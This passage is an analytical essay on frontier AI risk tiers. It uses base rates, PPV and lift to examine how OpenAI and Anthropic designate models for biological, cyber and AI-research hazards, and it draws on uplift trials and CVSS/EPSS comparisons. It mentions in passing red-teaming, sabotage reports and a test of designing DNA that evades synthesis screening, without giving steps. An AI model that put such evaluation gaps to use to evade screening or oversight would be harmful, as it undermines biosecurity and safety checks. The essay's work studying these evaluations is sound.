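| 10% | 50% | 5.0 | 90% | 90% |
| 50% | 90% | 1.8 | 90% | 50% |
| 90% | 99% | 1.1 | 90% | 90% |
| 99% | 99.9% | 1.01 | 90% | 99% |

The comparison in the last two columns comes from clinical psychology. Meehl and Rosen (1955), in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, argued that a test is worth using only if it leads to more correct decisions than the base rate alone would. When a condition is very rare or very common, even a good test may not meet this standard. If 1% of models are hazardous, someone who calls every model harmless is right 99% of the time, while the developer with good tests is right only 90% of the time.

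The standard treats a missed hazard and a false alarm as equally bad, which few people would accept for biological weapons. The point about extreme base rates still holds, because at a base rate of 99% a reader learns almost nothing from a High label.

*Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments* reports that Meehl and Rosen also noticed their colleagues tended to confuse a sign's sensitivity with its predictive accuracy. The same mistake is easy to make with tiers. Even if a developer is right that nearly every hazardous model is in High, many models in High may not be hazardous.

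### The limit on lift

The denominator in the PPV formula is simply the share of models that the developer designates, whether rightly or wrongly. Call this share d. Then PPV = sb / d, and dividing by the base rate gives:

Lift = s / d

Sensitivity can't be more than 100%, so lift can't be more than 1/d. If a developer designates 18 of its 20 models High, d is 0.9 and lift is at most 1.11. Neither better tests nor a different base rate can raise this limit. Nobody knows which models are hazardous, but an auditor can calculate the limit without that information.

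Data analysts use lift to see, for example, whether shoppers who buy one product are more likely to buy another. A lift of 1 means that two things occur together as often as they would by chance (JMP, *Association Analysis Performance Measures*, 2018). *Standardising the lift of an association rule* (McNicholas, Murphy and O'Regan, 2008) proposed judging lift against the range of values it could take, and *Standardizing Interestingness Measures for Association Rules* (Shaikh, McNicholas and colleagues, 2013) extended the idea to other measures.

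Unadjusted lift is more useful for an audit of crowding, because the standardised score can hide the problem. A developer that designates 18 of 20 models High, including every hazardous one, reaches the maximum possible lift and so gets a perfect standardised score, even though readers learn very little from the designation.

### Four ways to designate 20 models

The following cases are invented. Each has 20 models, and they differ in how many are hazardous and how many the developer designates.

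| Case | Hazardous models | Designated models | Hazardous among the designated | PPV | Lift | Hazardous among the undesignated | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare hazard, broad designation | 4 | 18 | 4 | 22% | 1.11 | 0 of 2 | 0.03 bits |
| Common hazard, broad designation | 16 | 18 | 16 | 89% | 1.11 | 0 of 2 | 0.27 bits |
| Rare hazard, selective designation | 4 | 8 | 4 | 50% | 2.5 | 0 of 12 | 0.32 bits |
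| Rare hazard, strict designation | 4 | 5 | 3 | 60% | 3.0 | 1 of 15 | 0.21 bits |

A high PPV doesn't show that a ladder discriminates between models, since most of it may come from the base rate. When the hazard is common, 80% of the models are hazardous to begin with, so a PPV of 89% means that a designation raises the probability that a model is hazardous only from 80% to 89%. When the hazard is rare, broad designation raises it from 20% to 22%. Lift is 1.11 in both cases.

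If the developer designates models selectively, it still catches all four hazardous models but designates only four harmless ones, so a designation raises the probability that a model is hazardous from 20% to 50%.

Lift covers only the models designated High, but learning that a model is below High can be more informative. When the hazard is common and designation is broad, this can lower a reader's estimate of the probability of hazard from 80% to zero. A reader learns much less from any High designation on that ladder, although only two models there are below High.

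The last column shows how much a label reduces a reader's uncertainty about whether a model is hazardous, in bits, averaged over both labels. By this measure, broad designation is about eight times as informative when the hazard is common as when it is rare, even though lift is the same.

The strict rule has the highest lift but misses one hazardous model. A reader can therefore no longer treat the lower tier as safe, although the probability of hazard there is 7%, well below the base rate of 20%. The information provided by the designation falls from 0.32 to 0.21 bits. Whether fewer false alarms are worth a miss depends on how much harm each would do. An auditor who reports lift should also report the rate of hazard among undesignated models, or say that it is unknown.

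Lift also calls for caution when numbers are small, because it can be high by chance. Hahsler and Hornik (2008), in *New Probabilistic Interest Measures for Association Rules*, compared real grocery purchases with simulated ones that had no associations, and found that lift was poor at filtering out random noise. If 4 of a developer's 20 models were hazardous and it designated one model at random, it would have a one-in-five chance of picking a hazardous one, which would give a lift of 5, the highest value possible in that situation.

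Catching every hazardous model is weak evidence of good judgement when a developer designates almost every model High, because it could also happen by luck. A developer that picked 18 of the 20 models at random would catch all four hazardous ones 63% of the time. If it picked only eight, the chance would be 1.4%.

### The limits for OpenAI and Anthropic

The following limits are based on the 2025 and 2026 designations and use the same counts as before. The count for OpenAI's High tier in cybersecurity includes models at Critical.

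| Ladder and tier | Models designated | Highest possible lift |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, High | 16 of 21 | 1.31 |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity, High or Critical | 12 of 22 | 1.83 |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity, Critical | 4 of 22 | 5.5 |
| OpenAI, AI self-improvement, High | 1 of 23 | 23 |
| Anthropic, chemistry and biology, ASL-3 or CB-1 | 16 of 19 | 1.19 |

Among Anthropic's models, an ASL-3 or CB-1 designation can raise a reader's estimate of the probability of the hazard by a factor of at most 1.19. The label can't raise that estimate at all for Anthropic's 2026 models, or for the OpenAI models counted in biology since July 2026, because each group is in a single tier. When a developer designates every model, lift is 1 and the PPV equals the base rate.

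Lift can't exceed one divided by the base rate. In self-improvement, it can reach the limit of 23 only if GPT-6.2 Astra is the only one of the 23 models with the relevant ability. If five of the models had the ability, lift could be at most 4.6.

The limit also depends on which models are counted. Suppose an auditor starts with a list of 20 frontier models, 18 of them in High, and adds 180 small models, none of them in High. The limit rises from 1.11 to 11.1. The designation may now separate frontier models from small ones very well, but it is no more useful for choosing between two frontier models.

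### The wet-lab trial

To estimate the PPV, an auditor needs to know which models are actually hazardous. In software security, researchers can measure PPV by observing which flaws attackers later exploit. Waiting for the equivalent evidence about biological weapons would mean waiting for attacks, so researchers instead run uplift trials, which compare how well people do a task with and without an AI model's help.

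*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) describes the largest such trial in a wet lab. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to two groups. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 77 could use AI models and the internet, while 76 could use only the internet. The participants worked without guidance on tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence.

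The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people in the AI group did so (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 27% with AI and 12% without it.

The ratio of the two completion rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, which is compatible with AI models either cutting the completion rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains that when only about 6% of people succeed, one or two lucky participants can swing the result. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead, at 7.8%.

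AI help looked more useful at the individual steps. In cell culture, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI access makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and put the probability of any benefit at about 86%. Because they chose this analysis after the trial, it deserves less weight than the measure they registered in advance.

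### What the trial can say about PPV

The trial gives a rough limit on how much mid-2025 models helped novices in a laboratory. The models probably fell short on average if material help means at least tripling a novice's success on a typical task, but they probably qualified if any real improvement is enough. The PPV of the designations made in 2025 could therefore be close to zero or quite high, depending on how much help an auditor requires, which OpenAI's word "meaningful" doesn't specify.

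The trial can't supply a PPV because it has no separate result for each model. Participants could switch freely between models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These included Claude Opus 4 and, from August, GPT-5, which were above a tier boundary, and Claude Sonnet 4 and o3, which were below it. Even a large benefit in the AI group would not have shown whether the designated models caused it.

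A null result from a trial of this size is also weak evidence that a model is harmless. Hong and colleagues calculated from the observed success rate in the internet group that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing the core tasks, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

Suppose an auditor ran a separate trial like this for each of ten designated models, and all ten doubled a novice's odds. Because the trials have low sensitivity, they would confirm only three or four of the models on average. The auditor would mistake the other correct designations for false alarms and estimate the PPV at about 36% when it was actually 100%.

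The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways and harder in others. Hong and colleagues gave participants a fully equipped laboratory and simplified some of the tasks. They also used models without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, which suits a test of ability. But participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to analyse. METR (2026), a post by one of the trial's researchers, cautions that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's effect outside the study.

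Precautionary designations also make a High label harder to interpret. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their precautions in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background. If such a model later proves harmless, the developer followed its own rule correctly, but a reader who took the label as a statement of ability was misled. Designating models in what Anthropic calls a "zone of ambiguity" raises sensitivity but lowers specificity. It also increases the share of models designated, which lowers the maximum lift.

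### Evidence from other uplift studies

The same generation of models looked much more helpful in tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology problems, some with up to 13 hours to work on them. Novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also did better than experts on three of the four tests that experts had taken.

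The 4.16 figure measures accuracy on problems, while Hong and colleagues' 1.4 measures success at laboratory tasks, so they don't contradict each other. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) also distinguishes digital analysis from physical work. It adds that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. An auditor who defines the hazard as help with knowledge and planning will therefore find a higher base rate than one who requires success in the laboratory.

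A later analysis of the wet-lab trial suggests that lack of manual skill was only part of the problem. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks from the DNA assembly task. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right materials, but many of them had requested several options and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used both the right materials and the right method in their final attempt, and 12 of those succeeded. The success rate for the manual work could therefore have been as high as 41% (12 of 29), rather than 21% (12 of 56).

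The models in the trial had given some of the wrong advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. The 2025 result is therefore a poor guide to the base rate among 2026 models. Even during the trial, according to METR, developers launched four new frontier models. A new trial might still not find a larger effect, because participants who used the wrong materials might have failed later anyway.

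In the July 2026 study by Gupta and colleagues, 527 teams of non-experts wrote attack plans, some with the help of an unreleased Amazon model. Experts scored the plans without knowing which teams had used it. The study confirmed material help with radiological weapons but not with biological, chemical or nuclear ones. After Amazon added safeguards and retrained the model, a repeat test did not find material help in any domain.

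The results also allow a small calculation of PPV, with weapon domains in place of models. Gupta and colleagues measured material help and also flagged a domain if experts rated at least 10% of the AI-assisted plans as showing expert-level instruction. All four domains met this threshold, with rates from 19% to 69%, but only one showed material help. The flag's PPV for material help was therefore 25%, the same as the base rate, so lift was 1.

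A cut-off of 50% would have flagged only the chemical and radiological domains, raising the PPV to 50% and the lift to 2. Four domains are far too few to set a cut-off, particularly one chosen after seeing the results, but the example shows how a low cut-off can make a sign uninformative.

The study can't show that the Amazon model is harmless in biology. Nobody carried out the plans, and the test for material help was strict enough to exclude a smaller benefit or one that appeared only when novices started from scratch.

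Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a small trial in which novices planned how to reconstruct a virus. Some had help from an early version of the developer's Beam model and others from Kimi K3, a rival model. The result was not statistically significant, and the trial had no wet-lab stage. Even a precise result would show only whether Beam adds to the danger from Kimi K3, because the trial would find no difference between two equally hazardous models.

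### Why testing designated models more closely distorts the estimates

Developers don't test all models equally. Reflection is running early wet-lab trials for more capable models, while Hong and colleagues chose models that had scored well on biology benchmarks. Anthropic judged Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, from automated tests alone. Concentrating tests on the models most likely to be dangerous is a sensible use of money, but it distorts estimates of how accurate the designations are.

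Suppose a developer has 20 models and designates 10 of them High. Five of the designated models are hazardous, and so are two of the undesignated ones. The developer runs a perfectly accurate trial on every designated model. The table shows what an auditor would conclude, depending on how many of the undesignated models also go through it.

| What the auditor uses | Sensitivity | Specificity | Base rate | PPV | Lift |
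|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true status of all 20 models | 71% | 62% | 35% | 50% | 1.43 |
| Trials of all designated models and half the others, one of them hazardous | 83% | 44% | 40% | 50% | 1.25 |
| Trials of designated models only | 100% | 0% | 50% | 50% | 1.00 |
| Trials of designated models only, with the others assumed harmless | 100% | 67% | 25% | 50% | 2.00 |

If hazardous models in the lower tier never go through a trial, nobody finds them, and sensitivity looks better than it is. Medical researchers call this verification bias. It can also make lift too low or too high. Lift falls to 1.00 if the auditor leaves out the untested models and rises to 2.00 if the auditor assumes they are harmless.

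The PPV estimate stays correct in this example only because the developer tested every designated model. If the developer had tested only its five strongest designated models, and four of them were hazardous, the auditor would have estimated the PPV at 80% instead of 50%.

Uplift trials can also influence the designations an auditor wants to check. Zhang and colleagues note that Anthropic's own trials with novices contributed to Opus 4's ASL-3 designation. Using those trials to confirm the designation would be circular, so the auditor needs a separate study.

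A developer can correct for uneven testing by choosing some undesignated models at random and testing them as thoroughly as the designated ones. If half of the undesignated models are tested this way, each hazardous one found counts as two. In the table's second row, this correction turns one hazardous model into two and restores the true figures. It doesn't work if the developer picks the undesignated models closest to the threshold, because they are more likely to be hazardous than the rest.

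To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the internet group's 6.6% completion rate, a trial needs about 320 people in each group. Testing 20 models separately against one shared internet group would take about 6,700 novices, compared with 153 in the original trial, which cost $1.9 million. METR proposes large trials about twice a year to check the quicker tests that developers run on each model. Such trials could include a few randomly chosen models from below High and measure progress on individual tasks, where success is common enough for smaller groups to show a difference.

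## Finding out why models collect in one tier

Models may share a tier because they all have the ability it describes, or because the developer's tests were too easy to rule any of them out. The number of models in each tier is the same either way, so an auditor looking for the cause has to examine how the developer assigned each model to its tier.

| Cause | Sign | Evidence that would separate it from the others |
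|---|---|---|
| Models passed a fixed threshold and the next one is far above | Scores well above the lower threshold's preset levels and well below the upper one's | An uplift trial in which even the weakest designated model gives material help |
| The developer designates whatever it can't rule out | Wording such as "treating as", or a statement that the evidence was inconclusive | An uplift trial in which some designated models give little help |
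| The tests top out | Scores near the maximum, or staff surveys in place of scores | A harder test that changes some designations |
| A model inherits a finding about another model | A comparison with the other model, and few tests of its own | Full testing of the model that inherited the finding |
| The developer left the upper tiers undefined or redrew them | No text for the next tier, or new text that took effect between releases | A judgement of the same models under both wordings |

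### A fixed threshold with a wide tier above it

Models collect in the tier above a fixed threshold as long as new ones are at least as capable as old ones. OpenAI's baseline for High in biology is fixed at 2021, and Anthropic's baseline for CB-2 is fixed at the AI models of 2023. Once a developer's weakest new model passes such a threshold, its later models will normally pass it too, and they will all be placed in the same tier until one reaches the next threshold.

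A model can take a long time to leave a wide tier. CB-1 covers help for people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree. To reach CB-2, a model has to replace one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. A model could improve from the level of a good tutor to that of a capable postdoctoral researcher without leaving CB-1.

Claude Opus 4.8, from May 2026, seems to be well inside this range. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the model scored 47% on a virology test with images, where experts averaged 22%. Anthropic also thought the model might save even specialists substantial time, which is more than CB-1 requires.

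The distance to CB-2 is harder to judge. In one task, models had to predict how well RNA sequences would work and then design better ones. Opus 4.8 beat the 90th percentile of human participants at prediction but didn't reach the 75th at design. The participants came from the top of the American job market for machine learning in biology, so scoring below their 75th percentile is weak evidence that a model is far from expert level.

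### Designations made because the developer can't rule a threshold out

*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (February 2026), the post that introduced Anthropic's rewritten policy, describes a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Anthropic's models passed most of the tests it could run quickly and easily, so it could no longer argue strongly that a given model's risk was low. But passing those tests didn't establish that the risk was high.

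Anthropic had expected its capability thresholds to be much clearer. Some models had obviously approached a threshold, but the company couldn't tell whether they had passed it, so it applied the safeguards as a precaution. Longer studies hadn't resolved this uncertainty. The wet-lab trial that Anthropic supported gave ambiguous results, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

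In October 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance and began to require a positive case that a model was far enough below each threshold, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Under that rule, a model can move up a tier because the case for keeping it down has weakened, even if nobody has shown that it has the ability associated with the higher tier.

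Caution alone doesn't necessarily crowd models into a middle tier, though. Suppose the true abilities of a developer's models are spread evenly from 0 to 100, with thresholds at 40 and 80. Each test result has a margin of error of 15 points either way. For simplicity, assume each result is centred on the true value.

| Rule for unclear cases | Lowest tier | Middle tier | Top tier |
|---|---|---|---|
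| None needed, because the tests are perfect | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Designate at both thresholds | 25% | 40% | 35% |
| Designate at the lower threshold, require proof at the upper one | 25% | 70% | 5% |

If the developer is equally cautious at both thresholds, models move into higher tiers but the middle tier stays the same size. The middle tier grows only when the developer places uncertain models above the lower threshold but below the upper one.

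Anthropic's decisions in 2025 partly fit this pattern. It placed Opus 4 at ASL-3 without having determined that the model had passed the lower threshold. In November it assessed Opus 4.5 against CBRN-4, which concerned raising a second-tier state bioweapons programme to the standard of a first-tier one. Anthropic ruled out that the model had reached this threshold, but wrote in its *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4.5 that doing so was "less clear" than it would like, partly because it had a limited understanding of such programmes.

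Anthropic had evidence for that decision. In a trial with experts, participants who used Opus 4.5 scored substantially higher and made fewer critical errors than those who used earlier models, but their remaining errors would still have made their protocols fail. Anthropic was uncertain about both thresholds, but this uncertainty led to a designation only at the lower one.

gentic.news' *Anthropic's CB-2 Gap Shows Biorisk Thresholds Need Intermediate Warning Levels*, an AI-generated summary of a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a general reason for this difference. To conclude that a model has reached CB-2, a developer needs evidence about the whole process of making a weapon, which it can't ethically test from beginning to end. To conclude that the model hasn't, it needs to point to only one missing step. The summary is a weak source for what Anthropic did, but the argument doesn't depend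 on it. The proposed remedy is to add warning levels between the thresholds, based on things a developer can measure, such as how much human correction a model needs.

Anthropic's wording is no more reliable than OpenAI's as a sign of whether a model was placed in a tier as a precaution. The company based Opus 4.5's ASL-3 protections on the model's "demonstrated capabilities". Six months later, when discussing Opus 4.8, it wrote that it was hard to be confident whether a model passed the nearly identical CB-1 threshold. Opus 4.8 was probably at least as capable as Opus 4.5, so the change in wording more likely reflects what Anthropic was willing to claim than a drop in capability.

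### Tests that no longer settle the question

A model met Anthropic's former AI R&D-4 threshold if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Anthropic had set test scores for this threshold and could easily rule out this ability in models that scored below them. Opus 4.5 roughly reached those scores in November 2025.

Anthropic then surveyed 18 employees who were among the heaviest users of Claude Code, its programming tool, and none of them thought Opus 4.5 could do the whole job. The company also judged that the model would lack a junior researcher's ability to stay on course for several weeks. It concluded that the model was below the threshold, but thought it plausible that a model with very effective supporting software might not be far from it.

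Three months later, the tests were even less useful. Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 had saturated most of its automated evaluations, which therefore "no longer provide useful evidence" for ruling out the next level of autonomy (quoted in lifearchitect, 2026, *The Memo*). Estimates of how much the model raised productivity ranged from 30% to 700%, so it could be either a handy tool or something that transforms a researcher's work. Anthropic again placed the model below AI R&D-4, but acknowledged that this judgment was becoming harder and more subjective.

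According to thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, the commentator Peter Wildeford found this reasoning flimsy and objected that Claude models were doing much of the evaluation themselves. Thezvi thought the testing had been rushed, but expected that proper tests would probably have supported releasing the model with the precautions already in place. The designation may therefore have been right even if the published evidence for it was thin.

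Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6 made the designation matter less. In it, Anthropic said it had promised such reports for all frontier models exceeding Opus 4.5 "so as not to rely on difficult and subjective assessments". The reports guard against a wrong decision about the threshold, but they also reduce the pressure to find the right one.

Saturated tests had opposite effects in the two domains. In biology, Anthropic could no longer rule out that models had reached the lower threshold, so it moved them up to ASL-3. In AI research, it replaced the tests with surveys and judgement, and models stayed in the lower tier. An auditor who finds a saturated test therefore also needs to know how the developer responded.

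Applying protections by default can also leave weak tests in place. By May 2026 Anthropic was doing this with CB-1 protections for new models at the public frontier, so it put its effort into better tests for CB-2 rather than CB-1. One CB-1 test checks whether a model can design DNA that gets past the screening used by companies that make DNA to order. Opus 4.8 succeeded for seven of ten pathogens, while Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model overall, succeeded for none. Anthropic thought the grading script had wrongly penalised a reasonable approach by Mythos Preview. Anthropic doesn't use this test to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, but a tier system will become worse at showing that any model belongs below a threshold if its lower-tier tests get less attention.

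### Findings inherited from another model

OpenAI placed Terra and Luna below Critical in cybersecurity because they were weaker than Sol. That reasoning is sound if they are weaker at everything the threshold covers. But OpenAI couldn't infer from Sol's High designation that Luna is also High, because a weaker model may lack an ability that a stronger one has. It needed results from Luna itself, and it reports that all three models passed the preset score for High on its capture-the-flag test.

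OpenAI may have used the same shortcut in biology. It concluded that none of the three models needed to be treated as Critical, but it published scores on the three tests for Critical for only one of them, Sol.

Evaluators can also apply a finding from a weaker model to a stronger one, if the finding is that the weaker model has the ability. Anthropic used findings from both weaker and stronger models to classify Opus 4.8. It expected that without safeguards the model's chemical and biological risks would at least match those of less capable models such as Opus 4.7, which supported CB-1. It placed Opus 4.8 below CB-2 because Mythos Preview, a stronger model, was below CB-2. Anthropic ran automated tests on Opus 4.8, but not the uplift trials or expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help from a model, that it had done for Mythos Preview.

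This reasoning is weak because it assumes that the more capable model overall is better in every relevant ability. Opus 4.8 did better than Mythos Preview on the DNA screening test and also at predicting how a full set of RNA sequences would rank, with a correlation of 0.79 compared with 0.77. Anthropic then looked only at the top 5% of sequences, where Opus 4.8 scored −0.03 and Mythos Preview 0.21. The narrower measure makes practical sense because only the best candidates would be made. But Anthropic introduced it to explain an inconvenient result, so it deserves less weight than a measure chosen in advance.

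Inheritance doesn't explain how the first model in a chain got into its tier, so an auditor can trace each chain back to the model that had full testing and look for the other causes there. For Opus 4.8, the chain for the upper threshold leads back to Mythos Preview. The chain for the lower threshold runs through Opus 4.7 to earlier models that Anthropic had also designated out of caution.

### Upper tiers that the developer left undefined

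Models can collect in one tier because the tiers above it haven't been defined. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that it had deliberately left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined because it was hard to specify the right safeguards for models still several generations away.

In March 2025, two months before it released its first ASL-3 model, Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for each level by the time it had models at the level below. It explained in the changelog that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". Since February 2026, its policy has used ASLs only for safeguards that the company already applies. Under the policy, a developer should instead make a strong argument that the risk is low at higher levels of capability.

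The difficulty of meeting the higher standards also played a part. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible". The company could have made ASL-4 and ASL-5 easy to meet, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

By 2025 Anthropic had written capability thresholds above ASL-3, even though the safeguards were incomplete, so the missing definitions explain less than they seem to. It judged Opus 4.5 against two of these thresholds, CBRN-4 and AI R&D-4, and placed the model below both. The incomplete safeguards may still have mattered indirectly, because a developer that doesn't know how it would meet the next tier's requirements has a reason to find that its models fall below that tier. Anthropic acknowledges that those requirements were very hard to meet alone, but there is no public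 evidence that this influenced any designation.

### The May 2026 change to CB-2

Anthropic rewrote the CB-2 threshold in version 3.3 of its policy, which took effect on 26 May 2026. Anthropic released Opus 4.8 two days later. Version 3.4 followed in July and kept the new wording.

| Element | Version 3.1 (April 2026) | Version 3.3 (May 2026) | Likely effect on the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model does | Significantly helps a team to create or obtain a weapon and deploy it | Replaces scarce expertise, so that a team can do everything from design to deployment without a world-leading specialist | Higher |
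| The team | For example, moderately resourced and backed by experts | Well resourced, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes | Unclear |
| Potential damage | Far beyond that of COVID-19 | Comparable to that of COVID-19 or worse | Lower |
| Baseline | Not specified | For example, the best AI models of 2023 | Clearer, but not obviously higher or lower |

Anthropic wrote in its policy log that it had revised the threshold to follow the threat more closely. In the system card for Opus 4.8, it called the change a clarification of what it had always meant, and said that its earlier arguments for placing models below CB-2 would also work under the new text. "Clarification" seems too mild, because the new text requires less damage and a larger contribution from the model. The first change makes CB-2 easier to reach and the second makes it harder, so the wording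 alone doesn't show the net effect.

The threshold may have become harder to meet, because the new wording gives less weight to the kind of help that Anthropic was least sure about. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 would give limited help to groups without the ability to develop novel weapons, but was uncertain how much they might speed up groups that already had expertise. Under the old wording, significant help to a team with experts could be enough if the weapon was sufficiently destructive. Now, speeding up the team's work doesn't count unless the model also replaces a specialist.

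The change can't have moved any model out of CB-2, because none had reached it. Mythos Preview was below CB-2 under the old wording, and its finding was carried over to Opus 4.8 under the new one. At most, the change may have kept some later models out. To check, Anthropic could judge its strongest models from the second half of 2026 under both versions and publish the results.

Critics have objected mainly to how high the threshold is. Before the revision, thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that CB-2 was a "super high threshold" because of the scale of damage it required. The new text partly addresses this complaint, but not the LessWrong argument that developers can't test the whole process of making a weapon. Because the new text lists the steps explicitly, it also gives a developer more chances to find a missing step.

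Anthropic has also revised its remaining threshold for automated AI research. A model reaches it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automation. The July revision clarifies that the overall pace has to rise. If AI tools doubled the speed of research while other factors halved it, progress would continue at its old pace and the models would stay below the threshold.

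Anthropic reasons that a constant pace gives no cause to expect runaway acceleration, which the threshold is meant to catch. That aim is sensible, but it means the tier no longer depends on the model alone. The same model could be above the threshold at one company and below it at another that had less computing power or was running out of ideas. thezvi wanted an extra threshold between the abilities of Opus 4.6 and this one. Anthropic acknowledges in its July policy that it may make sense to add thresholds that are earlier or easier to measure.

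### Where the causes overlap

Opus 4.8 shows signs of all five causes. Its virology score is more than twice the experts' average, yet Anthropic couldn't say with confidence that the model had passed CB-1. One of the tests had a faulty grader. Anthropic placed the model below CB-2 based on Mythos Preview, and had rewritten CB-2 two days earlier. Outsiders can't tell how much each cause contributed, and Anthropic may not know either.

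An auditor can learn more by asking separately why the model is above the lower threshold and why it is below the upper one. Opus 4.8 may be above the lower threshold mainly because of real ability or because of caution, since its own tests and the comparison with Opus 4.7 both left Anthropic unsure. It may be below the upper threshold because it lacks the ability, because the burden of proof is heavy, or because of the new wording. Anthropic reported that early results from new CB-2 tests made it somewhat more confident that its existing models were below the threshold. If the full results support this, a lack of ability becomes the best explanation.

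The public evidence that models collect in one tier because their capabilities have risen is clearest for OpenAI's cybersecurity tiers. A working attack is easier to verify than help for a novice in a laboratory, and OpenAI had defined a tier above High, which it used when it judged that Astra had reached it. The High tier was crowded for some months because several models had passed its threshold and none had reached the next one.

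Biology is more difficult because both readings are partly true. Anthropic wrote that it could "no longer" make a strong case for low risk, which implies it once could. Its models had improved enough to pass tests that used to rule them out, so even a precautionary designation reflects a real rise in ability. But the models improved on quick tests, and the wet-lab trial left open how much that improvement helps with physical work. The crowding in CB-1 is good evidence that current Claude models pass those tests, but much weaker evidence that each could help a novice make a weapon.

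The two readings can be tested on the weakest models in the tier. If rising capability explains the crowding, a good uplift trial should find material help even from small models such as Haiku 5.5 or Luna. If caution explains more of it, those are the models a trial is most likely to clear. The question remains open because developers tend to test their smaller models least. Finding material help from Haiku 5.5 would strongly support CB-1 for Anthropic's stronger models too, while finding none would count only against the designations of similarly weak models.

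## Crowded scales in software security, banking and hurricanes

Security teams, banks and weather forecasters also sort risks into a few tiers. Unlike an auditor of AI tiers, they can look back at which software flaws attackers used, which borrowers defaulted and how strong each storm's winds were.

### Software flaws scored 7 or above

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the technical severity of each publicly catalogued software flaw from 0 to 10. Epoch AI lists the bands in the notes to its dataset of flaws: Low (0.1 to 3.9), Medium (4.0 to 6.9), High (7.0 to 8.9) and Critical (9.0 to 10.0). A security team that can't fix everything might fix whatever scores 7 or above.

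That rule selects more than half the catalogue. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) found that 58.1% of published flaws, or about 110,000, scored 7 or above in December 2022. Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* put the share at 50.7% of about 239,000 scored flaws in early 2025. Companies fix only about 15.5% of their open flaws in a month on average, so a team that follows the rule still has to choose among flaws with the same label.

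Zafran, a security company, reports that 37.4% of the software flaws published in 2025 were rated High or Critical, down from 48% in 2024. It suggests that a new version of CVSS, designed to lower scores, contributed to the fall. But the mix of flaws also changed. The Linux kernel's developers now catalogue nearly all their bugs, including thousands they would once have treated as routine maintenance. VulnCheck, another security company, found that the number of Critical flaws stayed fairly steady over four years while Medium and Low flaws multiplied. A tier's share can therefore fall even when serious flaws are scored as before, just as adding small models to a list of frontier models makes the top tier of an AI scale look less crowded.

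Between July 2016 and December 2022, sensors around the world detected attempts to exploit only 12,243 of 192,035 published software flaws, or 6.4%. In a single month, the share is closer to 4%.

Security researchers can therefore measure the rule's PPV, which they call efficiency, and its sensitivity, which they call coverage. In Empirical Security's 2025 test, fixing every flaw scored 7 or above had a PPV of about 6% and a coverage of 74.6%. About 94 of every 100 fixes went to flaws that nobody was seen attacking in the next 30 days, and the rule missed about a quarter of the flaws that attackers did use. *Predictive Vulnerability Scoring System* (Roytman and Jacobs, 2019) put the PPV at 5% to 7%, so it has hardly changed in years.

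Dividing coverage by the share selected gives a lift of 1.47. The highest possible lift for a rule that selects 50.7% of flaws is 1.97, so the rule achieves about half of the possible improvement over chance. The maximum lift for OpenAI's cybersecurity ladder is similar, but nobody knows how close its designations come to it.

CVSS scores can be correct even when their PPV is low. Empirical Security's *EPSS* acknowledges that the CVSS documentation clearly describes the scores as measures of technical severity, not the chance of an attack. A flaw can deserve its 9.8 even if nobody ever exploits it. Likewise, a model can belong in High even if nobody misuses it. An auditor who borrows the PPV from software security therefore has to decide whether the hazard is the ability or its use, because the two can have very different base rates.

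### CVSS and EPSS at equal effort

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will try to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. A machine-learning model updates the estimate daily, using data such as the flaw's age, the software's vendor and whether anyone has published code for attacking it. FIRST, an international association of security teams, developed both EPSS and CVSS. Unlike CVSS, EPSS has no named tiers.

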